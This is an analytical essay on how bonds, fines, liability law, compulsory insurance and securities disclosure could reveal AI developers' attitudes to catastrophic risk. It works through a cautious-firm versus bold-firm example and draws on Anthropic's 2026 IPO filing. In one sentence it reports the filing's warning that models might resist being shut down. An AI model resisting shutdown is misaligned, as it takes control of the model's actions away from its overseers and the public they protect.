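Debt gives owners a further reason to gamble. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, explain why nobody would lend $100m to a business whose owner had put in $10,000. The owner would keep most of the winnings from a long shot, while the lenders would bear most of the losses.

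For example, suppose an owner has $1bn in a firm that owes $9bn. A safe project would leave the firm worth $10.5bn, and a gamble would leave it worth either $16bn or $2bn, with equal probability. The gamble is worth $1.5bn less on average. But after the firm has paid its creditors, the owner expects $3.5bn from the gamble and only $1.5bn from the safe project, so even an owner with no taste for risk would choose the gamble.

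Lenders can foresee this, so they charge more or write restrictions into the loan. The people an AI catastrophe would hurt are in a similar position, but they never agreed to take the risk and cannot set terms, so an overseer has to do it for them.

### A bond that the firm forfeits after a catastrophe

One possible term is a bond, a sum that the developer hands over in advance and loses if its model causes a catastrophe. A new model from the bold firm has a 2.75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so a bond costs that firm 2.75% of its face value on average, compared with 0.25% for the cautious firm.

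If posting a bond earns light oversight worth $0.2bn, the bold firm will decline when 2.75% of the bond is at least $0.2bn, which means a bond of about $7.3bn. That bond costs the cautious firm only about $18m, so it meets the single-crossing condition.

Tying up the money also has a cost. If this is 2% of the bond for either firm, a $4.2bn bond is enough to deter the bold firm, but the cautious firm's total cost rises to about $95m. The bond, like a tax on realised harm, also works poorly on firms that underestimate their risk. A bold firm that wrongly thought all its models carried a 0.5% risk would expect a $7.3bn bond to cost it $36m, and would post the bond.

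The calculation so far assumes that the bold firm can fund the bond with money beyond the $10bn it would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose instead that the $10bn is everything it owns. If it puts $7.3bn of that into a bond, a catastrophe takes the bond and the remaining $2.7bn, the same total it would lose without a bond. Because the bond adds nothing to its loss, the firm posts one and asks for light oversight. Both types of firm now post bonds, so the overseer stays at 50% confidence and refuses.

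A bond of more than $10bn would keep this firm out only because the firm could not raise the money, so the overseer would be sorting firms by wealth. A $7.3bn bond would work as intended only if the firm would otherwise still have at least $7.3bn after the catastrophe.

Shavell considers several ways to reach beyond a firm's own assets. Courts could hold a parent company or controlling shareholders liable, or imprison people who have no more money to lose. Lawmakers could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may keep out firms that should be allowed to operate. If a small developer's model would earn $1bn and had a 0.5% chance of causing $100bn of harm, releasing it would be worthwhile because the expected harm would be $0.5bn. A rule that required $100bn of assets would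 prevent that release.

### The penalties now in force

Anthropic took in $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. At that rate, it takes in $1m, the maximum fine under California's SB 53, about every eight minutes.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15m, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59bn in 2025 and $33.24bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Its maximum fine in 2026 is therefore about $138m. If its fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, the maximum will rise to about $1.5bn in 2027.

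The table shows what each amount would cost the two firms in the example, on average per new model, if they had to pay it only after a catastrophe.

| Amount at stake | Cautious firm | Bold firm |
|---|---|---|
| $1m (California's maximum) | $2,500 | $27,500 |
| $138m (EU maximum on Anthropic's 2025 revenue) | $0.35m | $3.8m |
| $1.5bn (EU maximum on about $50bn of revenue) | $3.8m | $41m |
| $7.3bn (the bond) | $18m | $200m |

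On these terms, none of the fines would deter the bold firm from seeking light oversight worth $200m. But an overseer can fine a firm for breaking rules without waiting for a catastrophe. A $1.5bn fine would deter the bold firm from falsely claiming to be cautious if the overseer caught at least one false claim in seven, but a $138m fine would not, even if the overseer caught every one. The EU's fines are therefore becoming large enough to matter for Anthropic. However, the EU's Code lets a developer choose its own acceptable level of risk, so a bold firm could openly choose a high level without making a false claim.

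Private lawsuits can cost much more than California's fines. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5bn to authors who had accused it of using pirated books. That was about a third of its revenue for the year. But those authors could point to particular books, and were to receive around $3,000 per book. The victims of an epidemic would have to show that an AI model had helped to cause it, and whose model it was.

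### Could developers pay for a catastrophe?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) takes $20bn to be about the most in damages that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay that much, but that many of the startups could not.

Those figures are now out of date for Anthropic. Trout valued it at about $60bn, but The Standard reports that some investors valued it at about $1.5tn shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026. A $20bn judgment would be just over 1% of that.

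A $100bn judgment would be harder to pay than the percentages suggest, because a developer's market value mostly reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and a catastrophe could wipe those out just when victims needed the money. Anthropic also has about $895bn of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, so its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left. After human extinction, nobody could collect damages, however wealthy the developer had been.

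Trout also doubts that money is these companies' main motive. Trout thinks the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much the same if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident, because they appear to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. If that is right, a bond reveals less than the calculation suggests. A leader could gladly forfeit billions for a better chance of winning, while another with the same attitude to catastrophe but less interest in the race would look more cautious.

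### When insurance prices could reveal an attitude

Compulsory insurance avoids part of the judgment-proof problem by collecting money before anything goes wrong. Shavell explains that a firm might not buy enough cover voluntarily because part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, that part would be 70% of the premium. For a developer that has $10bn and could cause $100bn of harm, it would be 90%.

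Suppose the law required $20bn of insurance, and an insurer could see how each firm decides what to release. The insurer would expect to pay out $50m per new model for the cautious firm and $550m for the bold one, so anyone who saw the premiums could tell the firms apart. The insurer would also base the premium on its own estimate of the danger, so an optimistic developer could not ignore the premium as it might ignore the threat of a lawsuit.

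The price difference could also change the bold firm's behaviour. If the firm agreed to shelve its 5% models, it would save $0.5bn in premiums per new model and give up only $0.25bn in expected gains. With $2bn of cover, it would save only $0.05bn and would keep releasing them. The firm would need at least $10bn of cover for the saving to offset the lost gains. If the policy also protected the firm from its own $10bn loss, releasing a 5% model would be worth $1bn to it instead of $0.5bn, so the minimum cover would rise to $20bn.

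But this works only if the insurer can tell the firms apart when the overseer cannot. Otherwise the insurer would have to charge each firm about $300m, and the overseer would learn nothing about either from the premium. The cautious firm expects to earn only $250m from a new model, so it would stop developing models, and the insurer would be left with the bold one.

Insurance can even make firms less careful. Shavell shows that when the law requires full cover, firms take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it; otherwise they take none. An electricity company worth $200m might pay for extra inspections at its nuclear plant to avoid losing that money. If it had to carry a $1bn policy, it might pay for them only if they lowered its premium.

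Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the question, collected cases of insurers making industries safer or more dangerous. Insurers put more effort into preventing losses when policies are large, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get disproportionate attention. Insurers are also better at preventing rare disasters than small, frequent accidents, because they cannot risk waiting for disasters to learn from. For example, studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces catastrophic accidents such as oil spills but sometimes makes firms less careful about routine pollution.

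Specialised insurers have a better record than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on the inspections. Mutual insurers, which their customers own, do particularly well because those customers share the savings from preventing accidents. Competition can reduce insurers' efforts to prevent accidents, since an insurer that pays to make a client safer may then lose that client to a cheaper rival.

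An insurer can also save money by helping a client avoid blame rather than prevent harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about the insured companies. Doing this for an AI developer would make the developer's attitude to risk harder to see. Trout therefore favours clear and strict liability, which leaves less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

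Trout's preferred law would apply to only a few leading developers and a short list of catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2bn of cover and could not buy it from its own insurance subsidiary. Trout would like the developers to form a mutual insurer, with a pool of insurers as the second choice. A $2bn policy would probably pay for serious inspections, but in the running example it would be too small to change the bold firm's releases.

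### The market for AI cover

In late 2025, according to Trout, few insurance policies mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected existing business policies to cover most of the problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims, although insurers were adding exclusions for AI as losses grew. Catastrophes were almost entirely uninsured. Standard policies excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment on any single claim.

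Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of around 6–10% of the maximum payout. Trout expected the market to fail for cover much above $500m. In the running example, a bold firm that released one model a year would have a fair premium of 2.75%, and a cautious firm 0.25%. A price of 6% or more for both would mostly reflect the insurers' uncertainty, so it would not help an overseer tell the two firms apart.

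Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share offering suggests that large amounts of insurance were still hard to get. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to insure a catastrophic AI incident. US property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1tn, by Trout's figures, so a $100bn claim would use up about 9% of it. The industry could survive that, but insurers are reluctant to stake so much on a few companies whose risks they cannot estimate.

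Trout's review of other catastrophic risks gives some reason to think insurers could learn to price AI risks. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well because they knew what kind of event to study. Terrorism caught them unprepared in 2001, as did the long business closures during COVID-19, but they improved once they recognised each danger. AI developers have already named many of the dangers that concern them, so insurers would at least know where to start.

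### What a share offering makes a company admit

Securities law is one of the few areas of law in which a developer already faces a large penalty for a false statement. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in the document that registers its shares for sale. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, and they can recover losses up to the offering price. The usual legal protection for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings.

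Anthropic raised $81.3bn in its offering, so a one-in-400 chance of having to repay it all would have an expected cost of about $0.2bn, as much as the bold firm gains by falsely claiming to be cautious. But investors would recover only the losses connected with the false statement, which would usually be much less than the full amount.

Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 pages to its own, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, that models might resist being shut down, and that it might not have time to evaluate new models properly.

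These warnings are weak evidence of caution because the law mainly punishes a company for leaving a danger out. Each warning gives the company some protection against a later lawsuit, so lawyers for a firm willing to take large risks would also want a long list. Anthropic still raised the money, though the warnings could have scared investors away.

Anthropic came closest to describing its risk tolerance when it told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It also said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Both firms in the running example could truthfully make both statements.

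A company also has to be careful not to contradict what its staff say in public. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that a filing that played down the danger would conflict with public statements by one of Anthropic's alignment leads. This pressure makes it harder to hide what people at a company believe about AI in general, but it does not make the company disclose how much risk it would accept from a particular model.

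Specific facts that a company could be sued for inventing, such as the training delay Anthropic disclosed in October, are more useful. A record of past release decisions and risk estimates would be even more useful, but securities law does not clearly require one, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against volunteering it.

Even then, the law would protect investors, not the public. If a firm secretly took more risk than it had claimed and nothing went wrong, its shareholders would probably have made money and would have no losses to sue over. If the risk led to a catastrophe, the firm might have nothing left to pay them.
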